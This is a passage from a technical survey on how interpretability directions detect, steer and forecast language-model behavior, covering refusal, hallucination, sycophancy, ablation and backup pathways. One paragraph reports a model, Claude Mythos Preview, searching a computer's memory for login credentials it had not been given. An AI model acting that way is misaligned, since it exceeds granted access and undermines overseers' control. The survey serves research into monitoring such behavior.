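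They built two detection directions. One was the difference in means between activations for invented and real things. The other came from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token it can produce. They averaged the vectors for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". They built a refusal direction the same way from words such as "cannot". Steering with the difference in means made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. Steering with the detection direction from the output weights reduced made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent, without causing refusals on questions about real things.

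In Galeone and colleagues' main result, the detection direction from the output weights has a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, so the two are about 83 degrees apart. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They regard this small, steady, positive value as a characteristic sign of the gap between detection and control.

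A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If the words' vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The same lists would then produce similar values in other models. The overlap does not affect the cosine between the difference in means and the refusal direction, which is −0.06, close to the 0.02 or so expected of unrelated directions.

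Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle to predict whether a direction will steer. Their two detection directions both separate invented from real things almost perfectly but are nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detection direction to measure the angle from. Even for the code markers, which steering removes completely, the difference in means is nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes them, so the only way to know whether a direction steers is to test it by steering.

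They also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent on new questions about obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent on questions about plausible inventions, such as a nonexistent treaty. It also made the model wrongly refuse one of 55 questions about real things. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. An earlier comparison of different angles used only 20 questions about invented things, and the model refused between 80 and 90 percent of them at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. The rotation may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

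How well these directions could forecast depends on the target. The probe detects that a place is invented, which is a fact about the question. In Llama 3.2-1B, which refused all the questions about invented things, such a detector would also forecast refusal perfectly. In Gemma, treating every detection as a forecast of refusal would be wrong most of the time. The refusal direction steers better, but it separates invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Galeone and colleagues do not report how well either direction separates the questions Gemma refused from those it did not, which a forecaster would need to know.

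### A push has three ways to fail

The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so the same push along a direction can have different effects on different inputs. This makes the difference between detectors and steering directions harder to handle. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits the effect of a small push into three factors.

Suppose we want to raise the probability of a concept, such as refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept, such as "cannot", and a 0 for every other token. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, the concept's total probability is the sum of rᵢpᵢ. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by approximately

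u = Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. It depends on the activation, so it differs from one context to the next.

The model turns logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating it gives

change in pᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

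change in the concept's probability ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is the covariance of r and u, again weighted by probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × corr(r, u)

Shafran and Geva call σ(u) the capacity, which is large if the push changes the output at all. They call σ(r) the responsiveness, which equals √(q(1 − q)) if the concept's probability is q. It is largest when q is one half and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. They call the correlation the alignment, which measures whether the push favors the concept's tokens over others and can be negative.

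Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "cannot", "Sure" and "The", of which only "cannot" expresses refusal. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a push changes their logits by 1, −1 and 0. The average change is

ū = 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.3

and the probability of "cannot" rises at a rate of 0.2 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.26 per unit of strength. The factors give the same answer:

capacity = √(0.2 × 1² + 0.5 × 1² − 0.3²) = √0.61 = 0.78

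responsiveness = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40

alignment = 0.26 / (0.78 × 0.40) = 0.83

This is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small pushes. At a strength of 0.1, the approximate rise is 0.026 and the exact rise, computed with the softmax, is 0.027. The next table shows what happens when the context changes.

| Context | Probabilities | Changes in logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Rate of change for "cannot" |
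|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Later layers mostly ignore the push | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.026 |
| Refusal is very unlikely | 0.01, 0.62, 0.37 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| The push favors another token more | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.12 |

In the last row, the push raises the logit of "cannot" as much as it did originally. But "cannot" still becomes less likely, because the logit of "The" rises three times as much.

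Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of ordinary text. They steered with each concept's difference in means and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness alone by 95 percent. When alignment was low, steering toward the concept could make the model express it less.

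Part of this follows from the formula itself, which requires a negative effect when the alignment is negative. The experiment also shows that the formula predicts effects well for the pushes people actually use, and that a concept's own direction sometimes points the wrong way. Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had at most 40 percent of the alignment of the best direction for the context being steered.

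Responsiveness may also explain a result from Sadeghi and Becker, who steered models toward answering "I don't know". Their direction worked well when a model had been giving varying wrong answers, but when it had kept repeating the same wrong answer, the direction raised "I don't know" answers by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A model that keeps repeating an answer likely gives "I don't know" little probability before steering.

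Capacity helps explain why detectors steer poorly. The output is sensitive to only a small part of the activation space, equivalent to about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Averaged over concepts, the differences in means had 26 percent more capacity than linear probes and 90 percent more than random directions of the same length. Given that 90 percent gap, even a difference in means for an irrelevant concept will probably disturb the output more than a random vector does, so outperforming random vectors is weak evidence that a direction has the intended meaning. Anthropic's pairs of train sentences are a stricter control.

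Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions with the most capacity, averaged over the training texts, and restricted the probe to those. They rated the steered text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept. Causal probes scored higher than ordinary ones by 118 percent in Gemma, 57 percent in Qwen, 23 percent in Mistral and 17 percent in Llama. Their median accuracy in detecting the concept was 90.4 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for ordinary probes.

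This takes little compute and keeps most of a detector's accuracy while giving much more control. But the causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which is far easier to compute. Capacity also measures influence on the output in general, so a probe confined to high-capacity directions may still change something other than the intended concept. For forecasting, the restriction removes information that the later layers make little use of. Whether this helps on new inputs depends on whether that information is still linked to the concept there. Shafran and Geva's test examples came from the same process as their training examples, so their results don't show whether it helps.

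### A steering effect belongs to a direction in a context

A direction's steering effect depends on the input as well as the vector, because J and p in Shafran and Geva's formula both change with the input. People often speak of "the refusal direction" or "the truth direction" as if its effect were a property of the vector alone, like its length, which is a mistake. A steering result describes a direction in the contexts where someone tested it.

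Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the effect of steering varied widely from input to input. They built steering directions for 40 datasets on behaviors and personality traits and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most earlier work had reported the average effect, but they computed the slope of the effect against steering strength for each input. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the inputs. Because they measured a gap between two logits and not a probability, low responsiveness cannot explain the variation. The later layers must have responded differently to the same steering vector on different inputs.

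Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Models were easier to steer toward an answer when it was "Yes" or had a particular letter, although Tan and colleagues had balanced both in the data. The easier letter varied by dataset. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that the direction represented a personality trait, when much of its effect depended on how the answer was labeled.

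They also extracted directions with one prompt and applied them with another, such as a prompt telling the model to show more of the trait. Directions that worked well with the original prompt tended to work with the new one, but less strongly on average. They transferred better when the model's unsteered behavior was similar under both prompts. This is a problem for forecasting, because a causal test is most useful when the new situation makes the model behave differently.

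*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, looks for signs that predict, before any steering, that a direction will be unreliable. Braun used 36 such datasets and the same Llama model, which was old by then. Each pair of training examples gives a difference between activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may describe few of the inputs well. Steering was also more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples separated well along the steering direction.

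That last result is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's because the two studies compare different things. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions for a single concept and find that the best detector is not the best steering direction. Braun compares behaviors, using the difference in means for each, and finds that the behaviors this direction detects well are also the ones it steers well. Good detection along the difference in means is therefore modest evidence that the direction has a causal effect, although adjusting the direction to gain the last few points of AUROC tends to weaken that effect.

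Braun also used seven types of prompt to extract directions for the same behavior. The directions differed but steered about equally well. A successful steering test therefore doesn't identify one vector as the model's representation of a behavior, and two equally successful vectors might score a new input differently.

Steering strength can matter as much as the input. In one transcript that Anthropic studied, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. The researchers steered the model with a feature associated with unsafe and risky code. A sparse autoencoder had found this feature in the model's activations. Adding the feature stopped the search, often because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting it also stopped the search, but the model continued the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate steering made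 the bad action more likely and strong steering made it less likely. The researchers think the feature represents both the idea of the action and its wrongness, so weak steering suggests the action to the model and strong steering makes it refuse.

A forecaster who tests such a feature only with strong steering could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a high score means the model is about to hold back. In the unsteered transcript, the feature was active while the model carried out the search, and it peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading the memory. The sign of the effect under strong steering is therefore a poor guide to what a naturally high score predicts. Testing several strengths, including some within the range the score reaches on real inputs, reduces the risk of this mistake.

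The effects of individual features can also change during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card's work on model internals, lists this among the limitations. Anthropic analyzed various early versions of the model and warns that their behavior may not fully represent that of the final version. A steering result from an early version therefore has to be repeated on the version that people will use.

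The same applies to a direction used only to read activations. Galeone and colleagues projected activations from Gemma 2-2B onto their detection direction before and after post-training. The direction hardly changed, since the output weights stayed almost the same. But real things scored about 23 units higher than invented ones on average before post-training, and about 50 units lower afterward. Anyone who applied a threshold set on the earlier model to the later one would have flagged the real places as invented.

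## Testing a direction by ablation: redundant information and backup pathways

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a direction when nobody is steering with it. The experimenter removes the direction while the model runs and measures how much of the behavior remains.

### The ablation test on models under pushback

To remove a direction w, we scale it to length 1 and subtract each activation's component along it:

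h′ = h − (h · w)w

Everything perpendicular to w stays the same.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used this test on models that give up correct answers when a user objects. They asked each model trivia questions from a pool of 568, then objected to its answer with a message such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They wrote 20 objections of four types, including appeals to experts and expressions of disappointment. They counted a flip if the model had been right and then committed to a wrong answer, and a hold if it kept the right answer.

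They recorded the activation at the last token before the model's second reply. For each question that had produced both flips and holds, they took the difference between the average flip and hold activations, then averaged these differences over questions to get the direction. Comparing within questions keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. They accepted a direction if it had an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions and clearly beat directions fitted to shuffled labels.

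They then removed the direction at every layer and repeated the conversations on held-out questions. They compared flips with and without the ablation, using only questions that the model had first answered correctly in both runs. As a negative control, they also removed a direction that had failed the gate, since an effect there would suggest that the procedure disturbs models generally.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flips without ablation | Change after ablation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
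|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed the gate) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the flips. Withdrawals fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, so the model did not avoid flips by withdrawing more answers. In Llama, the interval rules out a drop as large as 4.8 points. But the software that Aamir and Bin Adil used for ablations made Llama repeat itself in loops in 13 percent of replies, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1 percent in their ordinary software. The comparison is still fair, but the model was not working normally in either condition.

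The negative control is weaker than it looks. Aamir and Bin Adil write that removing the rejected direction had no effect, but the interval for that effect includes −4.8. Judging by the two intervals, the effects in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could be due to chance. The control also came from a different model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a better check for general damage, but they report no such test.

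The AUROCs in this study measure forecasting, because the activation comes from just before the reply. The Llama direction forecasts flips on unseen questions moderately well, although removing it prevents none. Some of this success may come from the wording of the objection. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types, and some types cause flips more often than others. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by fitting a separate direction for each type. These directions all had positive cosines with one another, so the main direction probably detects more than the type of objection.

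### Information that survives the ablation

Despite its ablation result, Llama may still use the information its direction detects, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation after the ablation.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no property y twice:

h = (y, y)

If a model stores y in both entries of a vector (y, y), a probe that reads the first entry has the direction (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second entry. The behavior breaks down if the later layers use the first entry and stays the same if they use the second, but the information is still there in both cases.

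Jiang looked for this in small four-layer networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far, or how deeply its brackets nest. For each network, he removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. On the bracket task, the new probe for a transformer matched the old one's accuracy of 1.000. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy for Mamba, another type of network, went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, removing one direction changed probe accuracy by at most 0.02.

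He then applied iterative nullspace projection, the repeated fitting and removal of probes that Elazar and colleagues had used on BERT, and stopped at 100 directions if a probe could still beat chance. On the odd-or-even task and a task about permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9 percent of their accuracy when he removed a single direction. When he removed the whole set, they lost 78 to 98 percent of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. They lost at most 3.9 percent when he removed the same number of random directions. The one-direction test had therefore wrongly suggested that these networks did not need the information.

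Removing many directions can also destroy other things the model needs. These layers had only 128 dimensions, and on the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 31 to 64 percent. The comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83 percent with the probes' directions removed and 4 percent with random ones removed. Jiang also tested two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. On the odd-or-even task, they lost 89 and 71 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for random directions. Most of these erasures were incomplete, so full removal might have lowered accuracy further.

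One of the 60 networks gave a much more convincing null result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5), and the network still solved the task as well as before. Its performance did not depend on the information at that layer in any form that a linear probe can read.

Jiang concludes that removing one direction cannot show whether a model needs the information, whatever the result. That is right about necessity, but a large drop is still useful to a forecaster. Suppose the later layers read only the first of the two copies, and a new input makes the copies differ. The behavior will then follow the first copy, and a forecast based on a probe of the second will be wrong. Removing each copy in turn would have shown which one to monitor.

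The result of an ablation also depends heavily on how the experimenter chose the direction. In Jiang's example, the difference in means points along (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies. More generally, removing a difference in means makes the averages of the two classes equal, so a new linear probe at that layer can't use a difference in averages. Jiang's directions came from trained probes, and removing those doesn't guarantee equal averages. Aamir and Bin Adil used differences in means, but they fitted each one at a single layer and removed it from every layer. Other layers may hold the same information along other directions.

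The invented refusal example from earlier shows how much the choice can matter. There m causes refusal, s only accompanies it, and the class averages differ by 2 on both. Removing the difference in means, (2, 2), eliminates the whole difference on m. The best detector points along (2, 8), and removing it takes away much less:

amount removed from m = 2 × (2 × 2 + 8 × 2) / (2² + 8²) = 2 × 20/68 = 0.59

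The remaining difference on m is 1.41, or 71 percent of the original. Both directions detect refusal almost perfectly, yet ablating the better detector would leave most of the behavior in place.

An independent researcher reported a similar contrast on an online forum for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Llama-3, a difference in means and a logistic regression probe both detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering with either one changed it gradually. Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the probe's direction had no detectable effect. The results of the same comparison for refusal varied by model, so the difference in means is not always the better choice.

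### Components that make up for the loss

Even if an ablation removes every copy of the information at one layer, later parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on another prompt. They did this for each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much every layer then added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. A later attention layer often added more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower this logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of what the ablation had removed, so the change in the final logit reflected less than a third of the ablated layer's contribution.

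Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as a difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Perhaps 30 percent of self-repair came from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

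Backups are hard to find because they may do very little until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying the name. Removing them lowers the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each one alone.

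Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures the effect of removing each head with the three main heads in place and again without them, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. To use this method, the experimenter must already know the main heads.

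Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backup components become active only after a failure. They had four models judge statements true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured how 81 later directions responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed, and 52 of those 68 opposed the neurons' signal. On this account, a component that always opposes a signal will oppose it less when the signal weakens, and an experimenter who compares only the intact and damaged models may mistake this change for repair.

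*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found opposition in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added and adjusts the correction to the size of that addition. When an ablation removes something at one layer, the next layer would therefore have removed some of it anyway.

A probe trained on ordinary activations can take compensation into account if it comes from opposition that is always active. Dormant backups leave little sign in ordinary activations, and a measure built on the main route may miss the behavior on inputs that use a backup. Ahmad and colleagues found constant opposition in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the name task, which supports that explanation there. Their main evidence concerns a single kind of answer, however, so dormant backups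 may still exist for other behaviors.

### Changes that do not show what they seem to show

A large effect can also be misleading, for example if the ablation has damaged the model in general. Random directions may again be too weak a comparison, because activations often vary little along them. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. Doing so eliminated at most 0.4 percent of above-chance accuracy, so the large drops he found on some tasks were specific to the probe's direction. Experimenters should also check that the output remains coherent, because a model that produces nonsense will often show less of the behavior.

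Removing a direction can also act as a push. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The midpoint, 4, would carry no information about truth. Ahmad and colleagues measure any other value v against this midpoint, which they call m:

dose = 2(m − v) / (value on the opposite statement − value on this statement)

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite kind of statement. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives

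2(4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2

so the ablation overshoots the value for a false statement. On a false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". An experimenter who meant to delete the information would have pushed every answer toward "false". Projection likewise sets the score to zero, and nothing guarantees that zero lies between the scores of flips and holds.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler error in interchange interventions. Consider an activation whose first entry differs between two inputs but which no later layer reads. Its second entry affects the output but is zero on both inputs. The activations are (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source, and the output equals the second entry, so it is 0 in both cases. Now replace the base's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's:

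(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes to 1, although the first entry does not affect it and the second entry was the same on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry disconnected and the second dormant. Ablation can fail in the same way. Removing v from the source's activation leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the output to −0.5.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the name task Gong and colleagues later studied. The method trains a direction to produce the desired effect, so it can learn to use a dormant entry. A difference in means cannot include a dormant entry, because the classes have the same average there, but a trained probe can if it uses the entry to cancel noise. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the inside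 of an MLP layer, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output.

Replacing the whole activation exposes the error. In the example, this changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that for small changes, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of replacing all of it. Here, replacing the component along v changes the output by +1, and replacing the component along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1. So if replacing one component has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, replacing the rest must have an opposite effect.

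Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search often produces such excesses. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the entire state just before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the input from one movie review to another. Changing only a single learned direction in that state had three times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole state rather than to maximize it. Not everyone accepts that dormant pathways explain the excess. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the model might instead use both parts of the direction, which normally cancel, but they doubt that so many layers would contain such pairs. Under either explanation, the direction alone is a poor guide to what the layer contributes on ordinary inputs. Its score may still forecast behavior if the disconnected part tracks something the model uses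 elsewhere, but a successful intervention gives no reason to expect that correlation to last.

### Whether a better probe is more likely to be causal

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude from their three ablations that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance. The only direction with a clear effect had the highest AUROC, but the estimated effects do not consistently increase with AUROC. Removing the rejected direction reduced flips slightly more than removing the one that barely passed. The models also differ in size and family. A fourth direction, in Qwen2.5-14B, passed with an AUROC of 0.720. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing it would have no effect, but they postponed the test to limit costs.

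Braun's steering results give their view some support, since he found that behaviors the difference in means separates well are also easier to steer with it. However, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe reads a property and how much BERT depends on it. Jiang's pretrained Mamba model is an extreme case. On the bracket task, its probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99.0 percent, but removing the probe's direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Removing the direction found at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

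A good probe can also be only partly causal. Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into features, then removed features from a model instructed to answer wrongly. Removing those that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for those that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random features.

General damage to the model does not explain this ordering. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and the 16 shared features made up only 5.7 percent of the activation's length, compared with 13.9 percent for the 16 features most aligned with the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the ordering remained but the gap narrowed. Removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and removing the probe's own flipped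 8.5 percent. Removing more features did not always strengthen the effect. Flips peaked at 31 percent with 96 shared features and fell to 10 percent with all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answers the other way.

Removing 16 shared features also flipped answers mostly in one direction, changing 86 from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", as one would expect if the removal pushed the model toward answering "False". The model became less accurate, so the ablation did not make it more honest.

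Removing the whole probe direction, which had an AUROC of 0.98, flipped 18.1 percent of answers. Removing 16 features flipped 17.6 percent. These features were selected without using the model's answers, by how much each contributes to the probe's score, which depends on both the feature's weight and how active it is. A large weight on a rarely active feature hardly affects the score on real inputs, so comparing weights alone makes the probe look less causal than it is.

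AUROC is therefore some evidence of a causal role when comparing different behaviors or models. If the score hardly differs between flips and holds, removing it can't eliminate much of what separates them. But among directions that all detect the same behavior well, a slightly higher AUROC is no reason to expect a larger effect from ablation. In the refusal example, a slightly higher AUROC goes with a smaller effect.

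### What the results allow one to forecast

The table applies when a direction detects the behavior well on held-out inputs and the experimenter has compared the effect of removing it with suitable controls and refitted a probe at the same layer.

| Effect of removing the direction | Refitted probe | Reasonable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes more than with controls | Fails | The behavior should follow the score on similar inputs, and on new ones where the model works in the same way |
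| Behavior changes more than with controls | Succeeds | The same, and if the copies come to disagree, the behavior should at least partly follow the one removed |
| No clear change | Succeeds | The score should keep forecasting on similar inputs; its causal role is open |
| No clear change | Fails | The same on similar inputs, with more reason to expect failure on new ones, unless a backup hid the effect |
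| Controls change the behavior as much, or the output becomes incoherent | Either | Only what the held-out AUROC supports on similar inputs |

These results do not replace the AUROC, because an ablation effect does not measure how well the score ranks cases and may differ on new data. The size of the effect does limit how much of the behavior the score can be responsible for. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation reduced flips only from 17.8 to 13.0 percent, so the model can still abandon a correct answer when the direction is absent, and a low score does not guarantee that it will keep its answer.

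## Predicting whether a model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues directly tested whether internal measures can forecast a model's correctness, which steering and ablation experiments cannot establish. They chose tasks that a model usually gets right, changed the prompts so that it made more mistakes, and used several internal measures to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The causal measures did better on average, partly because of which parts of the model they use and partly because of how they convert what is measured there into a forecast.

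### Five tasks and ten changes

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024.

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Changes to the prompt, with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies in a given range | 96% | Different currency sign, 91%; typos, 80% |
| Indirect object | Give the name that appears only once in a short story | 98% | Chinese names, 83%; new wording, 71% |
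| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | 90% | Another language, 86%; examples from a single country, 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | Options labeled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, 60%; an extra option claiming that A is correct, 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | 97% | Longer passages, 96%; new wording, 92% |

None of the changes affects how to work out the answer, so a model that solves the task systematically should keep solving it. Huang and colleagues picked changes that still caused mistakes.

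Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, usually 1,024 in total, and the forecasts were graded by AUROC. Balancing the classes doesn't change the expected AUROC, but it can make a measure's warnings look more useful than they are. Suppose a measure flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. In a balanced set, four in five flagged answers are wrong. On the longer Harry Potter passages, where only 4 percent of all answers are wrong, about one in seven flagged answers would be wrong.

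### How distributed alignment search locates a variable

The causal measures start from a guess about the algorithm the model uses. For PriceTag, Huang and colleagues took the following one from earlier research:

L = the price is above the lower bound

U = the price is below the upper bound

answer = "yes" if L and U are both true, otherwise "no"

Distributed alignment search, which Emneby and colleagues used to find a direction for birth years, looks for the part of an activation that holds a variable such as L. It learns a few perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix R, and uses them for an interchange intervention:

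h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

RᵀR keeps only the part of an activation that lies along those directions, so the rest of the base activation stays the same.

Suppose a base prompt asks whether $2 lies between $3 and $8. The lower-bound check (L) is false and the upper-bound check (U) is true, so the answer is "no". The source prompt asks whether $6 lies between $4 and $9, which makes L true. If the intervention copies only L from the source to the base, both checks in the base become true and the model should answer "yes". If the source price were $3 instead, L would be false in both runs and the answer should stay "no".

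Training adjusts R, but not the model, to make the predicted answers as likely as possible. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, then measured interchange accuracy, the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer. For PriceTag, they located both checks at the token for the whole-number part of the price, with L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12. The model also seemed to answer "no" when L was false, without checking U.

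The search optimizes for an effect, so it can find a mechanism that produces it but goes unused on ordinary inputs, as Makelov and colleagues showed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) warns that a learned alignment may also pick out features that are not in the model, much as a probe may memorize its labels. High interchange accuracy therefore needs further checks, such as forecasting new answers.

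### Two forecasts from the same variable

Huang and colleagues' stronger method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable from a new prompt can control the model's answers to old ones. For L in PriceTag, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, perhaps one with prices in lira, and record the activation at the price.
2. Choose an old prompt that the model answered correctly, and replace its L component with the one from the new prompt.
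3. Work out from the algorithm what the altered run should answer, and check whether it does.
4. Repeat with other old prompts. The score is the share of altered runs that give the predicted answer.

If 19 of 20 altered runs behave as predicted, the score is 0.95, and the forecast is that the model probably answered the new prompt correctly. If only 12 do, the score is 0.60. Averaging over old prompts reduces the influence of their other content. PriceTag needs the same test for U. A variant of the method uses the probability of the predicted answer's first few tokens instead of counting answers.

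The method assumes that a model that still computes the variable in the usual way is probably right. Predicting the altered run's answer in step 3 requires the new prompt's value of L, which can be inferred from the model's own answer or from the prompt. If the model wrongly but clearly computes that L is true, a check based on its own answer will miss the mistake. Inferring L from the prompt avoids this, but anyone who can do that for both checks already knows the right answer and doesn't need the activations.

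Value probing skips the intervention and instead trains a linear classifier, on correctly answered prompts only, to read the variable's value from the component that the search found. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If it assigns 0.98 to "L is true", the model has probably computed L properly, whereas 0.55 suggests that the activation lies near the boundary between the two values. One weakness is that the score can also be high for an activation unlike any in the training data, if that activation lies far from the boundary.

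### Where the causal methods win

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. Its AUROC averaged 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier method, which uses the model's confidence in the first tokens of its answer. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent, but this is the difference in AUROC in percentage points. The relative gain is 19 percent.

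The next table covers seven of the ten settings. Huang and colleagues tried four versions of the confidence score, and the table shows the best one for each setting. This favors the confidence score, since a forecaster would have to choose a version in advance.

| Change | Best confidence score | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
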